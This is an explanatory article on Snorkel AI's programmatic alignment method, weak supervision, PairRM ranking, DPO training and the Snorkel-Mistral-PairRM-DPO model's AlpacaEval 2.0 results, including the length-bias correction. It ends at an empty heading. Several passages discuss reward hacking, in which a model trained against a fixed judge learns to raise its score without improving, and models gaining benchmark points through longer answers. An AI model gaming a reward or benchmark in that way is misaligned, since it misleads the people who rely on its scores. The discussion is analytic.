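# Alex Ratner on programmatic LLM alignment and the Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO model

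## Background: preference data, weak supervision and Ratner's claim

Programmatic alignment adapts a large language model to the preferences of the organisation that uses it. The training data for this normally comes from people who compare thousands of the model's answers and mark the better one each time. In programmatic alignment, experts write rules for telling good answers from bad ones, and software applies the rules to produce the same kind of data. The term comes from Snorkel AI, a Californian company that sells software for programmatic alignment. In January 2024 the company released the language model Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO as a demonstration, and an entry built on that model came second on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard for chat models.

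Alex Ratner is the co-founder and chief executive of Snorkel AI. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Christopher Ré, and while there he started and led Snorkel, the open-source project that grew into the company. By July 2020, when the company came out of stealth, Ratner was arguing that having experts such as radiologists spend months labelling examples one at a time wasted most of what they knew. He called it "almost comical underutilization" in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020). A doctor who spots a cancer on an X-ray can point to the blob or jagged edge that revealed it, and Ratner wanted software that could use that explanation directly.

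### Preference pairs and reward models

Snorkel uses "alignment" to mean the last stage of training, which moves a model's answers towards what its users or its owner prefer. AI safety researchers also use the word in a broader sense, for whether a powerful system pursues the goals its makers intended. Hoang Tran, an engineer at Snorkel AI, explained in the company's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024) that developers pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, and finally align it.

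Alignment relies on preference pairs. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to move savings into shares. One answer explains how shares differ from a savings account and suggests talking to an adviser, while the other recommends a particular fund. A compliance officer marks the cautious answer as chosen and the fund recommendation as rejected. The pair can be useful even if neither answer is very good, because training uses only the comparison.

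In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores answers in place of a human judge. The common design gives each answer a number *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.94 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 72 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase its scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Nobody checks each answer at this stage, so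 training also reinforces answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the newer method used in Snorkel's demonstration, skips reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. A person or an automated system still has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

That decision is the expensive part. Meta reported collecting more than a million inputs from paid annotators for its Llama 2 models, a figure Snorkel researcher Chris Glaze cited in Snorkel AI's *How we built better GenAI with programmatic data development* (2023). Tran pointed out in *Programmatically scaling human preferences and alignment in GenAI* (2024) that once a model improves, its developers also need fresh judgements of its new answers. Hired annotators can tell whether an answer is helpful in general, but they don't know a particular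 bank's policies. The bank's lawyers and compliance staff know them but have other work to do. Ratner and several colleagues repeated the cost argument in a later Snorkel AI article, *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts*.

### Weak supervision

Ratner's remedy for the cost of expert labels predates ChatGPT. In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed that experts write "labelling functions" instead of labelling items themselves. A labelling function is a short program that takes an item and returns a label or abstains. The general name for this approach is weak supervision, in which many imperfect sources label the data and a statistical model combines their labels.

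Ratner gave a deliberately crude example in Software Engineering Daily's *Data Centric AI with Alex Ratner* (2023). A bank wants to find improper conversations among its traders, so someone writes a function that flags every message containing the phrase "insider information". The function will wrongly flag a trader who writes that he has no insider information, and it may flag only 3 to 5 per cent of messages. Ratner's users therefore write a couple of dozen functions, some of which look up lists of forbidden phrases, while others call a sentiment model or ask a large language model.

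The functions will disagree, and a simple majority vote would treat a careful rule and a sloppy one alike. The 2016 method instead estimates an accuracy α for each rule, meaning the probability that the rule is right when it votes. If the rules make their errors independently and both labels are equally common to begin with, each vote deserves a weight equal to its log-odds:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$$

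For example, three independent rules with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 might label a chatbot answer, with the most accurate rule returning "bad" and the other two returning "good". Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so "bad" leads by 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.72. Calculating the probability directly gives the same result. This pattern of votes has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if the answer is bad and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is good, and 0.108 is 72 per cent of the total. A majority vote would have labelled the answer "good". Training uses the 0.72 without rounding it up to 1, so that uncertain labels have less influence on the final model. That model learns from the text of the items and can also label items that none of the rules labelled.

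The rules' accuracies can be estimated without correct labels, from how often the rules agree. In the example, the 0.9 and 0.7 rules would agree on 66 per cent of answers, the 0.9 and 0.6 rules on 58 per cent, and the 0.7 and 0.6 rules on 54 per cent. Someone who saw only those rates could work out that the accuracies were either 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 or their mirror image, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Assuming that the rules are better than guessing eliminates the second set. Ratner and colleagues estimate the accuracies by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. They also proved that, with a fixed number of rules, the error shrinks with the number of *unlabelled* examples at the same rate as it does with labelled examples in ordinary training. In theory, then, an expert can write a few rules once and reduce the error by adding cheap unlabelled data.

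The proof relies on conditions that are hard to meet with chatbot answers. It assumes that, given the rules' votes, nothing else in the item helps to predict the true label, which is hard to believe when a handful of rules judge a long answer. The simple version of the theorem also requires the rules to be accurate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, though the paper describes that range as arbitrary. Independence between the rules matters more in practice. If the two weaker rules in the example both look for polite wording, they are effectively one rule with two votes. Users can declare such overlaps, and the 2016 paper shows how to model them. A blind spot shared by all the rules is worse, because it makes them agree more, and the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

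Weak supervision did well on the tasks its inventors tried. In 2016 it beat an older automatic labelling method by an average of 2.34 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Those tasks had definite answers, such as whether a sentence states that a gene causes a disease. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reported a user study in which experts built models 2.8 times faster with rules than with seven hours of hand labelling, and their models performed 45.5 per cent better on average. As chief executive of Snorkel AI, Ratner wrote in the company's *Enterprises must shift their focus from models to data in AI development* (2024) that users reach a finished training set ten to a hundred times quicker. That figure measures the time to produce a training set rather than a model, and unlike the 2.8-fold figure, it does not come from a controlled comparison.

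### The claim in January 2024

Programmatic alignment extends this technique from yes-or-no questions to the quality of whole answers. Tran, Glaze and Braden Hancock made the case for it on the demonstration model's public information page, which they signed for Snorkel AI; Ratner was not a signatory. They gave three premises: off-the-shelf models fall short of production quality for most company uses, building a model that ranks or scores answers is easier than assembling good long answers by hand, and small specialised reward models can steer a larger language model towards particular qualities.

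Ratner argued mainly that off-the-shelf models fall short. "Enterprises today are more interested in GPT-You than GPT-4," he said in a July 2023 announcement by Snorkel AI (2023). He also told Software Engineering Daily about a large drug company that wanted to classify and extract information from clinical-trial documents. GPT-4 with careful prompting reached about 66 per cent accuracy, while a far smaller model reached the low nineties after a couple of hours of programmatic labelling. At Snorkel's summit in January 2024, he presented a system for answering questions about a bank's legal documents, whose accuracy rose from 25 to 79 per cent in three weeks. He also cited a classifier for bank chat messages that improved from an F1 of 50 to 88. According to Ratner's slides, Snorkel AI's *Enterprise AI* (2023), better prompting alone took the same general model from 50 to 69, so the rules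 and fine-tuning account for only 19 of the 38 points gained.

These cases make it plausible that general models of 2023 did badly on private, jargon-heavy documents. Ratner also granted that such models can handle some tasks out of the box. But all of his examples have right answers, and success in classifying chat messages is weak evidence that rules can capture what makes a long reply good.

The intuition behind the premise about ranking is sound, since a tax lawyer needs an hour to write a model answer but only a few seconds to see that a draft is wrong. As worded, though, the premise seems to compare ranking answers with writing them, and RLHF annotators already only rank, so the case for programmatic alignment over RLHF has to rest on cost. It also depends on experts being able to turn what they notice into rules. Some of Tran's sample rules are easy to write because they concern only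 surface features: prefer answers laid out as lists, prefer answers that mention the company's name a certain number of times, mark down answers with too many adjectives. For harder qualities, such as whether a reply follows the company's workflow, Tran suggested using another language model and counting its judgment as one more noisy vote.

Later research on small reward models is fairly favorable to Snorkel. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that small models can rival ones more than 175 times larger at judging answers in certain tasks. They did surprisingly well on reasoning and safety but were weaker on open-ended conversation. These results are more encouraging for a bank that wants to enforce a few clear prohibitions than for a company that wants a chatbot people generally like better.

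Snorkel AI (2024) described the two-step procedure in an unsigned company post of 24 January 2024. First, users write rules in the company's software, and the resulting programmatic labels are used to train a custom reward model. Then the language model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them to produce large numbers of chosen and rejected answers for DPO. The experts' judgement therefore reaches the language model indirectly, through the rules and then the reward model.

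Ratner gave this idea one slide in his deck, under latest results, and left it out of his written summary of the January keynote. The slide proposed custom reward models to "steer LLMs without manual annotation", but his staff still called for some manual work. Glaze recommended always using expert labels for evaluation, and Tran wanted experts to annotate a small validation set by hand.

Snorkel AI has an obvious commercial interest in programmatic alignment. The rules are written in Snorkel Flow, its main product, and on the model's information page it invites companies that want their own reward models to get in touch. Snorkel AI itself supplied the figures from unnamed banks and drug companies, and outsiders cannot check them.

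By January 2024 the company had some evidence for the full procedure. In July 2023 two of its developers spent a day using rules to sort public chatbot data into high- and low-quality responses, then trained a reward model on the result. Tran used that reward model to choose preference pairs from a language model's own answers to 10,000 prompts. After DPO on these pairs, the language model's score on an earlier version of AlpacaEval rose from 77.80 to 85.20. The same training with an existing reward model from the Open Assistant project reached 83.31, so about 5.5 of the 7.4 points could be gained without Snorkel's rules. Tran also reported that, at a large telecommunications firm, expert rules improved F1 by 17 points in predicting which customer-support replies were good and followed the firm's workflow, but gave no figure for a chatbot trained with those predictions.

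Snorkel did no programmatic labelling of its own for the January demonstration. AlpacaEval tests how well models follow general instructions, so the company used PairRM, an existing general-purpose reward model. It said it was still preparing public demonstrations of the whole procedure on business tasks.

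## January 2024: how the model was trained and what it scored

Snorkel's team started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters that the French company Mistral AI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then trained it on its own answers, using PairRM to pick the good and bad ones. The model's information page, Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, lists the steps:

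1. Take about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and have the model write five answers to each.
2. Rank the five answers with PairRM.
3. Train the model with DPO, with the top answer as the chosen one and the bottom answer as the rejected one.
4. Start again from the newly trained model, for three rounds in total.

Three rounds of 20,000 prompts each produced 300,000 answers and 60,000 preference pairs, without anyone comparing answers by hand. The pairs leave out the three middle-ranked answers to each prompt. Snorkel didn't use the answers from other language models in UltraFeedback, so its model learned only from its own answers. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), a paper on a competing training method, describes the procedure as three rounds of iterative DPO.

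Fresh answers matter because the model changes between rounds, and pairs built from its old answers would correct faults it may no longer have. Hoang Tran of Snorkel AI added that a model can also pick up good behavior that nobody has demonstrated. If one answer happens to thank the user and the reward model ranks it first, training makes thanks more common. Tran overstated the contrast with the original form of DPO by describing it as learning from human-written documents. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also describes sampling both answers from the model and then having people label them. Snorkel replaced the people with PairRM and repeated the process.

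### How PairRM ranks five answers

PairRM compares two answers at a time, so ranking five takes some arithmetic. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) developed the method for an earlier version of PairRM. They argued that good answers often differ too subtly to tell apart by scoring each one separately, and that even people struggle to grade an answer without seeing the alternative. Their ranker therefore reads the prompt and both answers together and gives each answer a score. The difference between the scores, *s*<sub>ij</sub>, is the ranker's confidence that answer *i* is better than answer *j*.

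The order of the two answers can change the result, so the ranker compares each pair twice, once in each order. Five answers need 20 comparisons. By default, an answer's final score is the sum of its confidence over every rival, minus each rival's confidence over it:

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ij} - s_{ji})$$

For three answers, the confidences might look like this:

| | over A | over B | over C |
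|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| **B** | −0.8 | – | −0.4 |
| **C** | −0.7 | 0.6 | – |

Answer A scores (1.2 + 0.8) + (0.5 + 0.7) = 3.2. The same sum gives −0.2 for C and −3.0 for B, so A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues found that summing the confidences worked better than counting wins, which ignores how clear each win was, or running a faster knockout, which needs only four comparisons for five answers.

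PairRM judges answers fairly well for its size. LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)* reports that it agreed with human verdicts on 59 per cent of comparisons in one test, against 64 per cent for GPT-4 and 34 per cent for random guessing. It accepts at most 412 tokens of each answer, or roughly 300 words, so it can't properly judge the end of a long one. Its scores are also purely relative, so the top answer of five may still be bad.

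### The DPO loss

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward without too much drift from the original model. For any reward *r*, the model that best meets this goal satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. The formula for preference probabilities in the background section needs only that difference, so the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward scores. Training then minimises

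$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here *h*(*y*) is the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how much more or less likely training has made it:

$$h(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The other symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the chosen answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected answer (the "winner" and "loser").
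- 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer *y*, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
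- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training has moved the log-ratio to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, while the rejected answer has only a twentieth of its former probability. The loss for this pair is

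$$-\ln \sigma(0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3) = -\ln \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$$

Before training, the model and the reference are identical. Both log-ratios are then zero, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

The loss falls only slightly despite the large shifts in probability because β is small. With β at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a loss of 0.079, and the pair would have little further effect on training. A low β therefore lets the model move far from the reference. Training also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In the example, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

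The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely. DPO trains the model to favour one answer over another, but this doesn't guarantee that it will write the chosen answer more often.

Tran gave stability and cost as the reasons for preferring DPO to RLHF. In the team's earlier RLHF experiments, the loss sometimes exploded and the model became very repetitive. Rafailov and colleagues made the same complaint about RLHF, which keeps several language models running and generates text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with simpler and more stable training. Snorkel's recipe loses part of the saving because it still needs a reward model and five new answers per prompt, but the model writes those answers in bulk between training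 runs.

Because PairRM stayed the same in all three rounds, each round could reinforce the same mistaken preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge that doesn't improve limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher with the judge without getting better. Snorkel acknowledged that PairRM might favour long answers.

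### A rival that judged itself

Six days before Snorkel's announcement, researchers at Meta and New York University posted a very similar method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024). They also had a model write several answers and trained it with DPO on the best and worst. But the language model graded its own answers, instead of an outside reward model, giving each a score out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity.

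"Self-Rewarding Language Models" used Llama 2 70B, ten times the size of Snorkel's model, and first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading responses. Two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 and then 6,942 preference pairs, raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 9.94 to 15.38 and then 20.44. The model also became slightly better at judging responses, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent.

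Snorkel's model gained more, going from 14.72 to 30.22. But Snorkel started with a higher-scoring model, used more than five times as many pairs, and used an outside judge trained on six existing datasets, so the larger gain doesn't show that an outside judge works better.

Snorkel AI argued on the information page that self-judging may work for general models, while most companies need reward models guided by their own experts. This argument has some merit. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-judging in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the model already gives it. Such a reward carries no information from outside the model, so it couldn't teach the model a bank's private policies. Yuan and colleagues' method is more flexible, because a bank could add its policies to the grading instructions. The January demonstration didn't test whether a separate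 reward model would do better.

### The scores and the leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2.0 was three weeks old when Snorkel announced its result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then acts as the judge and compares the two answers to each instruction, in random order. AlpacaEval doesn't simply record a win or a loss. It uses the probabilities behind the judge's one-token verdict to calculate *p*<sub>i</sub>, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to instruction *i*. The win rate is the average, in per cent:

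$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

If there were only four instructions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the win rate would be 35. GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50 because it is compared with itself, so a model that scores 35 loses to it more often than it wins.

The table sets Snorkel AI's release scores beside those that Yuan and colleagues gave for other models that month.

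| Entry | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 |
| Snorkel's model with best-of-16 | 34.86 |
| Snorkel's model alone | 30.22 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 22.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 21.86 |
| Self-rewarding Llama 2 70B | 20.44 |
| Claude 2 | 17.19 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (Snorkel's starting point) | 14.72 |

Snorkel reported third place for the model alone and second place with best-of-16, in which the model writes 16 answers to each instruction and PairRM chooses the one to submit. The benchmark has 805 instructions, so this requires 12,880 answers, and fully ranking the answers takes 240 comparisons per instruction. Training had raised the score by 15.5 points, and best-of-16 added another 4.64. The standard error of a score near 35 is at most about 1.7 points with 805 instructions, so chance can't explain the gain from training. Snorkel didn't report a best-of-16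 score for the original Mistral model, so the results don't show how far PairRM could raise the score without training.

Snorkel AI wrote in the announcement that it had come second "with only an open-source 7B parameter model". This is misleading because the 7-billion-parameter model came third on its own. It reached second place only when it made 16 attempts per instruction and a second model, PairRM, chose among them. Snorkel AI mentioned PairRM in the announcement but left out the 16 attempts.

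Tran's April 2024 post is also inconsistent about the rank. Tran first says that Snorkel put a model at the top of the leaderboard, and later that the model came second to GPT-4. Both statements make sense if GPT-4 Turbo is left out as the yardstick, but the opening alone is misleading. Tran also claimed a lead of more than seven points over the next-best competitor. Dubois and colleagues show the leaderboard of 19 March, where Snorkel's best-of-16 entry scored 34.9 before any correction for length and two other PairRM entries scored 33.2 and 31.2. The lead was less than two points by then, but rivals may have joined after January, so the table doesn't disprove Tran's figure for an earlier date.

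The other scores are a reason for caution, since few people would have expected a 7-billion-parameter model to be more useful than GPT-4 overall. AlpacaEval's developers warn that its instructions may not represent advanced use and that its judge may favour style over factual accuracy. PairRM was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4, according to *UltraFeedback* (2023). Snorkel's model could therefore have picked up some of GPT-4's preferences through PairRM before GPT-4 Turbo graded it. The effect may be modest, since Dubois and colleagues found that judges' bias towards their own answers was often smaller than the differences between models.

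### What the demonstration tested

The demonstration tested only the second step of Snorkel's method, in which a reward model produces the preference pairs. Using a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, Snorkel raised a much larger model's score a great deal without new human labels, which is useful evidence for its premise about small reward models. The demonstration did not test whether a bank's lawyers can write rules that produce a good reward model.

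The second step wasn't new either. Yuan and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with introducing iterative DPO with a fixed outside reward model in 2023. Snorkel combined that method with an open model, public prompts and somebody else's reward model. Another team could have done the same without Snorkel's software.

The process as a whole still depended on human labelling. LLM-Blender describes PairRM's six training sets as human-preference data. That description doesn't fit UltraFeedback, but the others include votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and OpenAI's collection of human feedback on summaries. Snorkel avoided paying for labels because other organisations had already collected them. A company that wants a model to follow its own compliance policy can't count on suitable labels already existing.

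Snorkel replied that a general reward model "sufficed" for a general benchmark. That is fair, since rules written for one bank would probably not have raised the score much. For the same reason, AlpacaEval was a poor test of company-specific alignment. Tran wrote that Snorkel would probably not use PairRM for customers, but would work with their experts on a different reward model. One example was a financial chatbot that must never give anything resembling personal financial advice.

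Such a rule would be hard to enforce with the January recipe even if the reward model were perfect. If all five answers to a customer's question recommend a fund, the least bad one still enters the training data as the chosen answer. The bank could throw out such prompts or ask a compliance officer to write an acceptable answer, but Snorkel's four steps include neither.

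## From February 2024: the leaderboard's length bias and independent tests

Snorkel's model wrote longer answers after training, and AlpacaEval's judge tended to prefer long answers. The model's average answer grew from 1,676 characters to 2,736, while the GPT-4 Turbo answers used for comparison averaged 2,049. Snorkel AI conceded on the model's information page that length might be one reason for its high rank. The page cites a paper from 28 January 2024, so Snorkel edited the page after the model's release and may have added the warning then.

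### How much length mattered

Dubois and colleagues measured the bias by changing only the prompt. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, its win rate dropped from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, won 9.2% with the concise instruction and 24.4% with the detailed one. By comparison, Snorkel's training had raised its model's win rate by 15.5 points.

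People also prefer longer answers. In tests for the first version of the benchmark, AlpacaEval reports, crowd-workers preferred the longer answer 64 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of annotators in 62.2 per cent of cases, while a single annotator matched the others in 65.7 per cent. AlpacaEval's developers therefore did not correct for length at first. Dubois and colleagues explain that length became a problem when the benchmark became a leaderboard. Length can be a fair sign of a good answer until model developers train for a high score, and then a model can gain points by writing more.

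Length alone didn't improve an answer's results with the judge, though. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers with versions that repeated the same text three times. The tripled answers won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly, but thorough ones did well, which suggests that length helps mainly by adding information.

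Hu and colleagues then wrote a short prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15.47 to 29.89, almost exactly the gain that Snorkel got from three rounds of training. The comparison is loose because the two models differ, but a short prompt was evidently enough to reach a raw win rate of about 30.

The reason Snorkel's model came to write so much is less clear. In his April 2024 post for Snorkel AI, Tran blamed PairRM's bias towards long answers. Yue Wu and colleagues suspected the same bias in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, but when they had PairRM choose the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model, the chosen answers averaged 1,529 characters, fewer than the model's usual 1,676. PairRM also picked slightly shorter answers from Snorkel's trained model. DPO may be partly responsible, since Hu and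 colleagues cite several earlier studies in which it lengthened answers.

### The length correction

Snorkel asked for a correction that was likely to lower its own score. On AlpacaEval's GitHub page, Tran proposed a length-balanced win rate, which is the equally weighted average of the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate where its answer is shorter. Dubois and colleagues credit the idea to Viet Hoang Tran Duong, apparently Tran's full name.

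Suppose that a model writes the longer answer to 700 of the 805 instructions and wins 36 per cent of those comparisons, but wins only 20 per cent of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 33.9 per cent. Its length-balanced win rate, which weights the two groups equally, is 28 per cent. This second rate is unstable because half of it depends on only 105 answers.

Balázs Galambosi, who later co-wrote the paper with Dubois, replied in the same thread with a length-normalised score. An X user called Teortaxes suggested something similar. Dubois and colleagues tested a version that divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

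AlpacaEval adopted a regression instead. It predicts *q*, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model *m* to the baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

As in the DPO loss, σ is the logistic function. The other terms are:

- θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
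- *z*<sub>m</sub> and *z*<sub>b</sub> are the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of their difference in length.
- φ<sub>m,b</sub> measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length count for little more than moderate ones.
- γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub> measures how much the tested model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

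After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, AlpacaEval sets the difference in length to zero. The length term disappears, and the average of the remaining predictions is the length-controlled win rate:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

For example, suppose the model and difficulty terms for one instruction add up to −0.8, φ is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, and the predicted probability is σ(−0.34), or 41.5 per cent. Without the length term it is σ(−0.8), or 31 per cent. This corrected figure is an estimate, because nobody shortens the answer and asks the judge again.

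Dubois and colleagues compared the four scores on three measures. The first is the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 1 means both lists rank the models in the same order. The second is how much the score varies across a model's concise, standard and verbose prompts. For the third, they tried to cheat by cutting GPT-4's bad answers down to a few characters.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with prompt | Points gained by cheating |
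|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The cheat works because a simple regression would attribute the defeats to the answers being short and then correct for it. AlpacaEval limits this with a penalty on large values of φ, which cut the cheating entry's score from 25.9 to 12.2, still well above its raw score of 3.7. Tran's proposal was much easier to cheat and raised the correlation by only 0.01. Even the rise to 0.98 is not quite conclusive, since it is based on 38 models and the test comparing it with the raw score's correlation gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

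AlpacaEval switched to the length-controlled win rate on 12 March 2024, according to the changelog in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*. On the leaderboard of 19 March, the correction lowered Snorkel's best-of-16 entry from 34.9 to 30.0 and moved it from second place to tenth. The other two PairRM entries each lost eight places too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places to just ahead of Snorkel.

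By 9 April Snorkel's entry was twelfth. Tran attributed part of the fall to newer models and more of it to the correction. The March figures support this, because the eight-place drop is between two rankings of the same models.

Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the rankings. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses. Deliberate exploitation seems unlikely in Snorkel's case, since the company disclosed the problem and asked for the correction.

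### Independent results

Wu and colleagues' paper gives the most complete independent results for Snorkel's model, which they used as a baseline for their own method, SPPO. Besides AlpacaEval, they used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions with a judging method similar to AlpacaEval's, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores out of ten. They also used GSM8K, a set of math word problems with fixed correct answers.

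| Measure | Original Mistral model | Snorkel's model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 14.72 | 30.22 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 17.11 | 26.39 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,676 | 2,736 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.58 |
| GSM8K | 41.93 | 36.77 |

Both raw win rates match Snorkel's to two decimal places, so Wu and colleagues may have taken the AlpacaEval figures from the leaderboard instead of rerunning the test.

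The correction reduces the gain from training from 15.5 points to 9.3, but it doesn't fully separate length from quality. About 2.4 of the 6.2 points removed come from raising the score of the original Mistral model, whose answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The logistic curve also makes the same length effect worth more points to a model scoring near 50 than to one near 10. If longer answers win partly because they contain more information, the correction removes credit for some useful content as well as for padding. It doesn't remove any advantage from formatting or tone.

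Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the two with AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each answer with a GPT-4 Turbo answer of similar length. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. All three improved, but by less than on AlpacaEval. Snorkel's training probably also made its model's answers better, with their length making the improvement look larger.

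PairRM could also raise the score without any training. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model raised the length-controlled win rate to 22.45, achieving more than half of the gain that Snorkel got by training. Training is still more efficient for a company with many users, because the trained model generates only one answer per question.

Attempts to repeat Snorkel's recipe had mixed results. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompt source and reward model. Their length-controlled win rate was 23.81% after the first round, 24.23% after the second and 22.30% after the third. The second-round result was 7.1 points above the starting model, compared with Snorkel's gain of 9.3. They had an interest in showing that their own method, SPPO, was better, but they did tune the DPO version, choosing the settings whose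 results PairRM preferred most often. SPPO reached 28.53%, with answers averaging 2,163 characters.

The other tests give the model modest support. The gain on Arena-Hard suggests that the improvement carried over to harder questions, though the paper gives no length-controlled score for it. The 0.07 difference on MT-Bench is negligible, and Wu and colleagues' own DPO models scored only 7.0 to 7.1 there, below the model they started from.

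Snorkel's model got noticeably worse at the GSM8K mathematics problems. The drop was probably not due to chance, because Wu and colleagues' DPO model also fell on GSM8K, to 32.30 after the third round. However, Snorkel's average across the six tests that include GSM8K rose slightly, from 65.74 to 66.31, helped by a four-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on PairRM's preferences therefore did not make the model worse in general, but a bank that needed reliable arithmetic would have had to check for it separately.

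### What the correction leaves out

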